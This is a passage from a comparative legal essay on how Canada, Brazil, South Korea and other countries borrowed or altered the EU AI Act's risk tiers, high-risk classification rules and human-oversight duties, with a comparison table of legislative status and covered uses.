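Critics objected to this gap. They also objected that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill, and that the bill defined harm as something that happens to individuals, so it dealt poorly with damage to a whole community. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill a long set of amendments. They named seven classes of high-impact system: those used for employment, decisions about access to services, biometrics, moderating and ranking online content, and health care and emergency services, and those used in courts and tribunals and by police. Most of these have counterparts in Annex III, though the class for online content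 does not. The amendments also separated the duties of developers from those of the organisations operating a system, as the AI Act separates providers from deployers.

The bill therefore most closely resembled European rules about a year and a half after its introduction, when the committee was already studying it together with a complicated privacy reform. The committee had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau obtained the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the session and, with it, this bill and every other government bill that had not passed.

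The lapse is weak evidence against risk tiers, since bills on different subjects died on the same day. The government's decision not to reintroduce AIDA after the April 2025 election, even though the seven classes were already drafted, is stronger evidence. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister that May, soon said that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

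In June 2026 the government announced a different programme, consisting of a digital safety bill (C-34), a privacy bill (C-36) and a national AI strategy. C-34 was introduced on 10 June (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). It would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice, *Bill C-34*, 2026), though ministers and the press mostly call it the Safe Social Media Act. Its best-known provision would make social media platforms block children under 16 (CP24, *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media*, 2026).

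C-34 also covers AI chatbots. *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), a Canadian Press report on paNOW, says chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly", with measures to reduce harmful content and protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. The bill starts from a type of service and the harm it may do to its users, rather than sorting AI systems by use. The systems at the centre of AIDA, such as software that ranks job applicants or screens loans, would fall outside C-34 because they are neither chatbots nor social networks.

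The new bill also has different sources. The phrase "duty to act responsibly" and the idea of a Digital Safety Commission both appeared in Canada's Online Harms Act, a 2024 bill that lapsed on the same day as AIDA. The age limit resembles the one Australia enacted in November 2024. Canada still looks abroad for ideas, but no longer mainly to the EU for AI rules.

Although the bill follows a different model from AIDA, Parliament again has to vote on duties whose content the government will decide later. The law professor Michael Geist, a critic of the bill, reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that in the October Commons debates, government members defended leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, and that one claimed settling everything in the text would produce a 1,500-page bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, likewise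 told the Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. The repeated reliance on later decisions suggests that the gap in AIDA came more from Canadian drafting practice than from anything in the European model.

C-34 has moved faster than AIDA did. On 23 October, Griffin's *‘Waiting too long’* (2026) reported that young people were still calling for a stronger bill on the eve of the second-reading debate. By 5 November the bill was before the Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting mid-month. The culture minister, Marc Miller, appeared before the committee in late November, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes to the text. On 5 December the bill still needed a committee report, a final Commons vote and Senate approval.

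### Brazil: half a legislature

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved an AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021, before the European model arrived. The bill set out principles and guidelines but imposed few enforceable duties, and the Senate did not adopt it. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists, chaired by a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to prepare a replacement. The commission studied foreign laws, held hearings and delivered a draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it as PL 2338 the following May. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), an agenda from June 2024, lists PL 2338 alongside PL 21/2020 and a third bill, so senators had both the lighter domestic text and the European-style one, and they built on the latter. This history fits well with Watson's claim that lawyers prefer an authoritative foreign rule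 to a new one, since legal scholars and judges wrote the draft.

The Brazilian jurists took more from Europe than the Canadians did. Their bill had a top tier of "excessive risk", which it mostly banned, and a list of high-risk uses with heavier duties. Vilela reported that the version the Senate passed bans, among other systems, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and tools that predict crimes. Vilela counts four tiers (excessive, high, medium and low) and Bologa counts three, but they agree on the top two, where nearly all the duties fall.

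The Brazilian drafters also added a chapter of rights for people affected by AI, including rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review, which the AI Act offers only in part. These rights have their origin in the GDPR, which lets people object to decisions made solely by automated means. Park describes how other jurisdictions copied that provision into their own laws, as Brazil had done in its 2018 data protection law. Senators later added payment for authors and artists whose work companies use to train AI. The bill relies on impact assessments that developers and users of high-risk systems would carry out themselves, and it has no CE mark or counterpart to Europe's network of notified bodies.

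Passing the bill in the Senate required a compromise, because government and opposition senators disagreed about passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by a symbolic vote, in which members do not record their positions, according to Brasil de Fato. The full Senate passed it on 10 December. Brasil de Fato (2024) counted almost 200 amendments by the committee stage, and the Senado Federal's official record shows senators still filing amendments 243 and 244 on the day of the final vote.

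TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes that vote as unanimous, but the Senate's record shows that the opposition Liberal Party asked for a separate vote on one amendment the same day. Senators had agreed to pass the bill without agreeing with all of it. In an earlier debate, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, one speaker had predicted that the Chamber would send such a complex text back with changes.

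The Chamber did not get as far as changing it. It set up a special committee under Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee began by reopening the choice of regulatory model. The first theme in Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) was the definition of AI and the advantages and disadvantages of different ways to regulate it. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In December the federal government sent Congress a complementary bill to set up the system of regulators that would apply the law.

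Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, then agreed a timetable with Ribeiro. The report was due on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber's vote on 27 May, but the Chamber missed both dates. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber wanted an understanding with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. By 1 October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

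PL 2338 was still stalled after the elections. On 23 November, in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) blamed a group of deputies aligned with the technology companies for holding up both this bill and one on competition in digital markets. He expected them to delay as long as they could and then push the difficult subjects into later regulation. Ten days later the Chamber had passed the competition bill (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The group can therefore lose a vote when the Chamber's leaders decide to hold one, but the leaders had not done so for PL 2338.

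Brazil's bill is less fragile than Canada's was. The new Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, most unfinished bills are shelved at the end of a legislature, but those that came from the Senate, as this one did, are exempt. The special committee ends with the legislature, so deputies would have to form another one or send the bill straight to the floor. A new rapporteur could keep the Senate's tiers or rewrite them.

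Other Brazilian authorities have issued their own AI rules without waiting for the general law. The electoral court wrote strict rules for the 2026 campaign. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution, in force since 26 August, treats AI as a support tool, leaves diagnosis and treatment to the physician and forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient. The telecommunications agency, Anatel, requires operators to follow eight AI principles, including non-discrimination and explainability. TozziniFreire presents these measures as filling a gap. They may also make it harder to fit the general law around existing rules, because regulators have positions to defend and industries already follow the sectoral procedures.

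### South Korea: a European class in a Korean kind of law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, sixteen days after Brazil's Senate voted. The act combined 19 bills, and members had been proposing AI laws since 2020, so the European Act was one influence on a debate that was already under way. A 2023 draft used the term "high-risk" for some areas of AI and included the principle that companies could generally release products first and face regulation afterwards. The National Human Rights Commission objected to that principle. The final act omits it and uses the term "high-impact AI", which Canada also used.

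The act regulates three classes of AI. High-impact AI covers listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and loan screening, and anyone offering it must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible and have people supervise it. Companies offering generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

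Europe also has a computing threshold, but the Korean government's decree sets Korea's at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's, and the Korean rule applies to AI systems rather than general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, as the point at which developers had to report to the American government. This part of the Korean law looks at least as American as European, though drafters might arrive at a round number independently.

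South Korea did not adopt a banned tier. Civic groups had asked for one, but the Assembly decided against it. A company that built a social scoring system in Seoul would therefore have to check privacy, discrimination or criminal law to find out whether it was legal. The Assembly also left out mandatory assessment before sale. Bologa writes that developers of high-impact systems must file a risk review with the science ministry, but the act requires less. A company must judge for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the ministry to confirm.

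The omissions are easier to understand given that the law is a "basic act" (*gibonbeop*), which Korean legislators use to set national policy for a whole field. Such an act typically requires the government to publish a plan every few years, creates a committee to coordinate the ministries and authorises spending. Legislators add more specific statutes later. The AI Basic Act requires a plan every three years, gives a presidential committee on AI a legal basis, and provides support for research, training data, start-ups and data centres. The duties on risky systems make up a modest share of its text.

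Judged only by those duties, South Korea's law is a weak copy of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. That matters to a rejected loan applicant, who gets no benefit from a subsidy for data centres. But the Assembly also wanted the law to build an industry, so by its own aims the law succeeds partly if Korean AI companies grow. A comparison with the European text would miss that, though growth would not excuse ignoring the protections the law also promises.

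South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to fine companies for at least a year. The Assembly had already amended the act, mainly to strengthen its measures for promoting AI, for instance by encouraging public bodies to buy AI products. South Korea is the only one of the three main borrowers to pass the first test, which is to enact a law and bring it into force, and its version requires the least of companies.

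### Smaller borrowers

Peru legislated early, passing Law 31814 in July 2023, a short statute that promotes AI and commits in general terms to a risk-based approach. A decree of September 2025 added the detail, separating prohibited uses from high-risk ones and giving sectors different deadlines to comply. Bologa counts two Peruvian AI laws and seventeen further bills, and reports that analysts doubt the country has the capacity to supervise any of it. Peru's executive could revise the risk classes by issuing another decree, so they are easier to update or weaken than Europe's.

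In May 2024, Chile's government proposed Latin America's closest copy of the European rules, and the lower house approved the bill in 2025. It keeps the four European risk levels, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk, but drops the European procedure. Companies would classify their own systems and would not need a certificate before selling them.

Kazakhstan's AI law, which its president signed in November 2025, grades systems by the harm they could do and bans certain functions, such as manipulating people or social scoring. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 with high, medium and low risk tiers. The medium tier covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, which is roughly what the European transparency duties cover. An earlier draft had a fourth tier for unacceptable risk, which the final law replaced with a separate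 article listing prohibited acts.

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It borrowed the term "high-risk" and the division between developers and deployers from the EU, but it defined high risk by the type of decision involved, such as decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and it targeted only discrimination. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026. The EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI before any company had to follow them.

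| Law | Status | Tiers taken | Tiers changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: AIDA | Lapsed in January 2025 | One class with heavy duties, "high-impact" | No banned tier; no list of uses until the 2023 amendments |
| Canada: Bill C-34 | In a Commons committee, December 2026 | None | Duties follow the type of online service |
| Brazil: PL 2338 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; pending in the Chamber, December 2026 | Banned uses; high-risk uses | Adds individual rights and payment for copyright holders |
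| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | High-impact uses; transparency; computing threshold | No banned tier; threshold ten times higher |
| Peru: Law 31814 and decree | Law of 2023, decree of September 2025 | Banned uses; high-risk uses | The executive sets the classes |
| Chile: AI bill | Lower house approved it in 2025 | All four levels | Companies classify their own systems |
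| Vietnam: AI law | In force since March 2026 | High risk; a medium tier close to the transparency duties | Bans in a separate article |
| Kazakhstan: AI law | In force since January 2026 | Graded risk levels; banned functions | General duties in place of detailed product rules |

### Does the AI Act have few imitators?

Bologa argues that Europe's AI rules are "inspiring few others". Many countries imitated the GDPR and the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, but on AI the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan have chosen lighter or narrower rules, and the Trump administration has moved to remove existing AI rules. Norway is adopting the AI Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it routinely adopts the EU's internal-market law, so it hardly counts as an imitator.

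The count is out of date. Bologa presents AIDA, one of the two main imitators, as still under discussion, but it must already have lapsed, because the article mentions actions of the second Trump administration, which took office two weeks after the bill lapsed. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since enacted laws with risk levels, and Peru has issued its decree. Studies that treat bills as laws have the same problem. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) set out to compare binding AI rules from five jurisdictions and warned that loose talk of "AI regulation" can give the public a false sense of safety. By December 2026, three of its five texts were not in force: AIDA had lapsed, PL 2338 was stuck in Brazil's legislature, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office.

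The number of imitators depends largely on what counts as imitation. By the end of 2026, no country outside the EU's own legal orbit had enacted the whole European system, with bans, detailed high-risk duties, technical standards and outside inspection for some products. But South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have each enacted a general law that singles out risky uses and puts heavier duties on them. Peru has done the same by decree, and one house in each of Brazil and Chile has passed a bill to do so. Bologa is right about the whole system, but the idea of risk tiers has spread much further than "few imitators" implies.

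Bologa's explanations fit this split better than they fit a general lack of interest. One, from the legal theorist Ugo Pagallo, is that the Act combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a patchwork that foreign regulators struggle to read. That gave them a reason to copy the outline and skip the details, as most borrowers did. Another is cost. Bologa writes that start-ups must pay auditors before launching anything. This overstates the burden, because most providers of listed uses assess themselves and many systems have no such duties. Documentation and testing still cost money, however, and every borrower trimmed them. The third explanation, from Almada and Anca Radu, is that the EU legislated ahead of international efforts at the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, which gave countries that preferred a common approach a reason to wait.

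Bologa also expected that a scandal could send politicians looking for a ready-made law. Canada is one test of this. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the suicide of the teenager Amanda Todd and the massacre at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia form the backdrop to the debate on C-34, and the minister cited Tumbler Ridge before the committee. The government already had a European-style AI bill, AIDA, with amendments written, but it chose an online safety law instead. The harms that alarmed the public came from social media and chatbots, and a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit would not have addressed them. A scandal about biased loan decisions might have led the government back to AIDA.

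Park lists the ten countries with the most private investment in AI from 2013 to 2023. Of the non-European countries on the list, only Canada, in fifth place, and South Korea, in ninth, borrowed the European model. Canada dropped its bill, and South Korea enacted the least demanding version. The top four, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Israel, regulate AI through narrower rules or existing law. Park favours that approach and cites their choice in support of it, but it may only show that countries with large AI industries have more to lose from regulating them. Either way, a company that meets the European high-risk duties will find few large markets outside Europe where the law requires the same work.

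## Whether "high risk" covers the same systems in each country

Hiring is on Europe's list of high-risk uses and South Korea's list of high-impact uses, and it was on the lists that Brazil's Senate passed and Canada's government proposed. Software that ranks job applicants could still carry heavy duties in one country and none in another, because each law attaches its own conditions to its list. Europe and South Korea differ most in how they treat systems that leave the final decision to a person. In Europe, this has almost no effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk, but in South Korea it can mean the system isn't classed as high-impact.

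### How Article 6 sorts a system

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as it stood after the 2026 amendments.

To be high risk under the product route, a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that product must need assessment by an outside body before sale. Only some of the AI in regulated products therefore qualifies, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) point out. The Omnibus narrowed the route further. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health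 and safety. A connected appliance is also excluded if its use of the radio spectrum is the only reason it needs an outside assessment.

Other systems are high-risk if the provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The annex names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. For example, it covers software that scores a person's credit or prices life and health insurance for individuals, but not software that detects financial fraud or prices car insurance.

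A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

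Small differences in what the software does decide whether an exemption applies. In its draft guidelines on Annex III, the European Commission treats a program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for as procedural. A program that marks documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify because it evaluates the evidence. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions only prepares a decision, but software that recommends an outcome plays a decisive part in it. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would classify them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

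A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants does this, so its provider cannot use any of the exemptions. The rule also protects people other than the applicants. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies. It might qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

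Having a recruiter approve each ranking would not change the result. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of a system because it is high-risk. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task or refines finished work.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, which gives them a reason to find one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their systems in a lower class. They note that the Commission has never set out a method for calculating risk. The draft guidelines leave less room for this than the article's general wording, because they treat the four conditions as exhaustive and require no separate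 estimate of how dangerous the system is. A provider then has to argue about what the software does, which an inspector can check more easily than a claimed probability of harm.

The Commission should have published these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, and the part on Annex III runs to almost 150 pages. The consultation was to end on 23 July, and the target for a final version was the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. In early December, a year before the rules for listed uses begin, companies still had only the draft.

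### South Korea: a listed area and a serious effect

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in certain areas. An English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten of these areas. They include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. Another covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The government can add areas by presidential decree.

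A system must meet both parts of the definition. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes how the science ministry's draft guideline applied them. A company first checks whether its system falls in a listed area, then assesses how serious the effect is, considering the rights at stake and how much the system increases the danger to them. When deciding whether the system meets the definition, the company should also consider its social acceptability and its benefits, which Ebers criticised the EU's AI Act for giving too little weight.

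In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo stresses that companies have a legal duty to review their systems before offering them. Lee advises them to keep a record even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, since they may otherwise be unable to prove that they checked. A company that is still unsure can ask the ministry to confirm the system's classification by submitting descriptions of the product and its training data. The ministry may consult a specialist committee. Lee recommends allowing time for this in the launch schedule, since an answer can take a long time. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for getting a ruling in advance.

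The seriousness test also depends on how far people intervene in practice, and the ministry has used its guideline to make the class much smaller. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the January 2026 version covers fully automated hiring and, in public services, certain fully automated decisions about eligibility, ranking and cost. It covers loan screening only in certain cases where AI significantly affects the result, and medical devices only in the highest risk category. Park concludes that the ministry largely excluded systems in which a person takes part in the decision. The ministry said that few existing uses qualified apart from self-driving cars at level 4 and above, which need no human driver under at least some conditions.

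On that reading, the job-ranking software is high-risk in Europe but falls outside the Korean class if a recruiter makes the final choice. Lee is more cautious, because a tool that ranks applicants may in effect decide whom to reject, whereas a spelling checker for CVs only helps a recruiter. If the recruiter simply copies the ranking, Lee doubts that a human name on the approval form would make the effect less serious. Lee also thinks a system with only an approval button could be used as evidence that the review was a formality. The statute supports this caution, since it mentions employment assessments without requiring full automation. Companies are unlikely to get a judgment on this soon, because the government has suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year.

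The guideline is also easy to change. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records a version from 22 January, the day the act took effect, and a revision a week later. In September the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (서울신문, 2026) that the government was revising it again, aiming for January 2027 and promising publication by mid-2027 at the latest. The government could therefore widen or narrow South Korea's high-impact class considerably without a vote in the National Assembly.

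### Brazil's list and Canada's seven classes

The text that Brazil's Senate passed lists high-risk uses in Article 14 and closely follows Annex III for hiring, education, essential services, emergency calls, courts and migration. It adds self-driving vehicles in public spaces and AI that supports medical diagnosis, which the European law covers mainly through product rules. Several entries set conditions. For instance, AI used in student admissions is high risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision. The text also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result. This exemption closely resembles the European one but lacks the rule that excludes systems that profile people.

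The bill would create a national system of AI regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority. These regulators could define the listed uses in more detail and identify new ones. They would have to consider the probability and severity of harm and apply at least one of several criteria, such as discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups or damage that is hard to reverse. Developers and users could assess a system's risk themselves, but a regulator could reclassify it.

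An earlier Senate draft also listed systems that recommend or distribute online content on a large scale to keep people engaged. Senators removed this entry before the vote, after pressure from technology companies and others. They also added a clause under which only a specific law may regulate AI that moderates or recommends content where this could affect freedom of expression. Without that clause, the regulators might have restored the entry through their power to extend the list.

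AIDA originally left its list to later regulations, but the companion paper set out the factors the government would consider. Some of them follow the European proposal almost word for word. In both texts, the factors include whether "for practical or legal reasons it is not reasonably possible to opt-out", as well as people's economic or social circumstances and age. In the EU, the Commission uses these factors to decide whether to add uses to an existing list, but Canada's drafters adopted them without such a list.

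The seven classes the government proposed in November 2023 were broad. The employment class covered pay, promotion, training, transfer and dismissal as well as hiring. The services class covered decisions on whether to serve someone, what type of service to offer, what to charge and what priority to give them. It would have covered loan screening and apparently all insurance pricing, including for car insurance, which Annex III leaves out. The amendments would also have let the cabinet change the list of classes by regulation.

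### Seven uses compared

The table compares the legal texts and adds the Korean guideline where it narrows the statute.

| Use | EU: AI Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act | Brazil: Senate text | Canada: AIDA with 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | High-risk | Listed; the guideline covers full automation | High-risk | High-impact |
| Credit | Scoring of individuals, except to detect fraud | Loan screening; the guideline covers certain cases where AI significantly affects the result | Not named; could count as an essential private service | High-impact, as a decision about services |
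| Health care | Medical devices that need outside assessment; access to public care; emergency triage | Health services and medical devices; the guideline covers only the highest-risk devices | Support for diagnosis and procedures that poses a relevant risk to patients | High-impact, except medical devices |
| Policing | Several uses, including judging evidence and the risk of reoffending | Biometric data for investigations and arrests | Analysis of crime data and evidence; some prediction of crimes by individuals banned | Tools that assist police officers |
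| Education | Admission, grading, placement and exam monitoring, at all levels | Assessment of pupils up to secondary school | Admission, assessment and monitoring | Not named |
| Content recommendation | Not listed | Not listed | Left to a separate law | High-impact, along with content moderation |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | Energy, drinking water, nuclear and transport; the guideline covers fully automated energy and water supply | Safety devices for traffic, water and electricity, if decisive | Not named |

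All four texts cover hiring, health care and policing in some form, but they differ in which systems they cover. The Korean guideline excludes most of the hiring systems that the European law covers. An AI system that a university uses to choose its students would be high-risk in Europe and probably in Brazil. The Korean entry for student assessment does not extend beyond secondary school, so in Korea the university would have to determine whether admission falls under the general entry for decisions about a person's rights.

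Canada's list included the ranking of social media posts, which is not on the European list because Europe regulates it mainly through the Digital Services Act. It omitted power grids and water supply, which the European list includes and where a failure could hurt many people at once. Europe treats AI in infrastructure much like ordinary product safety, while AIDA's classes mostly concerned decisions about individuals and the content they see.

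### Who decides, and what can change the answer

In all four jurisdictions the company usually makes the first assessment, so the main difference is what happens afterwards. A European company that claims an exemption has to register the system, so outsiders can notice a doubtful claim. A Korean company must review its system but need not tell the public what it concluded. It can ask the ministry for a ruling, which gives it more certainty than a European provider can get, but only companies that already have doubts are likely to ask.

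Regulators have less power to change the high-risk list in Europe than in Korea or under Brazil's bill. The European Commission can add a use to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and only if its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. It could add another kind of hiring software, but adding social media recommendations in general would require a new law. Korea's government can add an entire area by decree. Brazil's regulators could add uses in any field except where the bill requires separate legislation. These wider powers help a country respond to new harms, but make it harder for companies to predict which uses will be listed.

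Being covered by existing product law can add AI duties in one country and remove them in another. In Europe, a surgical robot is high-risk because it needs an outside safety assessment. Canada's amendments excluded medical devices from the health care class, apparently because the Food and Drugs Act already covered them. South Korea keeps some regulated products in the class but relaxes their duties. Park reports that a government decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the law for their sector. Europe has moved some way towards the Korean approach. According to the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amended Act requires the Commission to specify which duties can be limited for AI in regulated products.

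Public bodies can be the most important users of AI for the people affected, who cannot choose another police force or immigration office. The European list has whole areas for law enforcement and migration, and Brazil's text also covers both. South Korea lists decisions by public institutions, and its definition of an AI business includes government agencies. However, the guideline's focus on full automation leaves out many systems that advise officials. Canada's bill named policing as a high-impact use but exempted federal institutions, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, so the policing class would mainly have applied to companies that sell policing tools.

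### How often companies cannot tell

The best-known attempt to measure uncertainty under Article 6 predates the final Act. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems from business using the drafts then available. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk but could not classify the other 40 percent, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18 to 58 percent. The sample does not represent all AI systems, and legislators have since added exemptions and the Commission has drafted examples. No comparable count for the amended Act has appeared. Repeating the exercise with the draft guidelines would show how much they reduce the uncertainty.

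Korean companies already have to apply the high-impact test, so there is evidence from practice. Eight months after the act took effect, the government's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency rules, according to the Electronic Times report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The report also describes continuing confusion over the high-impact criteria, but at most 249 enquiries could have been mainly about them. The figures would miss any company that did not ask for help because it wrongly assumed it was exempt.

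The lawyer Kang Ji-won gave more specific examples at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. ZDNet Korea's report, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), says Kang asked whether the entry that mentions hiring and loans also covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring. Kang wanted a definition that lets companies predict the answer, not one that includes all of these uses. Kang also said it was unclear how the law treats lenders that build AI for their own internal use. When an employee consults an AI score before deciding, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, which can be difficult even for the employer.

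Kang's first three questions have clear answers in the European text. Annex III covers life and health insurance pricing but not automated investing. It also covers promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers, and assigning tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. The uncertainty in Korea comes largely from the words "such as" in the statute, which make hiring and loans examples of a wider category. An open category can cover harms that the drafters did not foresee, but companies have to guess what else it includes.

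In Korea, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other Assembly members have proposed a bill that would classify AI as high-risk if it significantly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management, as iNews24 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The bill would bring the statute closer to the European list, but it would change little in practice if the ministry applied the same full-automation standard that it uses for hiring.

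### Whether the lists should match

A country that borrows the EU's rules has good reasons to write its own list of high-risk uses. The harm an AI system does depends on how widely people use it, whether they can avoid it and what other laws already restrict it. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider all of these factors before adding a use to its list. Canada's companion paper likewise included adequate regulation under another law among its factors. A country that applied the EU's criteria to its own conditions could therefore end up with a different list. Ebers also found that the EU never properly explained why it chose its eight high-risk areas, which weakens the case for copying them.

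The objection to a shared label is that people will assume the laws cover the same systems. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) groups the Korean act with the EU's AI Act as a comprehensive regime and describes the Korean requirements as "addressing high-risk AI systems", although the Korean term is "high-impact" and the ministry thinks few existing systems qualify. Comparing the statutes does not remove the problem. FPF's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) sets the two definitions side by side, but it was published before the January 2026 guideline and so could show only the wider Korean list. A reader could reasonably have concluded from it that the two laws treat hiring software in much the same way.

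This objection is a reason to explain the differences, but it does not show that every country should adopt Annex III. South Korea's legislators reduced the confusion a little by replacing "high-risk" with "high-impact", a term Park traces to Canada's bill. Brazil kept the European term, but its list no longer names credit scoring, which the 2023 version did. A bank that relied on the label could prepare for duties it does not have, and a borrower could expect protection the law does not clearly give.

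Local conditions can justify exempting self-driving cars that already comply with a strict sectoral law. They are a weak justification for Korea's treatment of hiring systems, because nothing suggests that a biased ranking approved by a busy recruiter harms Korean applicants less than applicants elsewhere. Park attributes the ministry's narrowing of the high-risk class to worries about overlapping rules and the burden on industry. These are legitimate concerns, but they have no bearing on how large the risk is.

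## Whether human oversight is the same duty in each country

A law can require human oversight of AI systems without giving people a right to human review, or the reverse. Oversight is a duty on companies to have people who can understand, override or stop a system while it is in use, such as a recruiter who checks an AI ranking before inviting anyone to an interview. It applies even if nobody objects to a decision. Review is a right of the person affected, who has to find out about the decision and ask for a review, as when a rejected applicant complains and a manager reconsiders.

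The AI Act requires human oversight but gives people no right to human review. Article 86 lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but they must rely on the GDPR to have a human reconsider the decision. A legislature that copies only the AI Act therefore leaves out part of the protection that a job applicant has in Europe.

### What Article 14 requires

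Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text with a summary, says the oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. For example, the company selling the hiring tool might add a screen showing why an applicant ranked low and instruct employers to check a sample of rejections.

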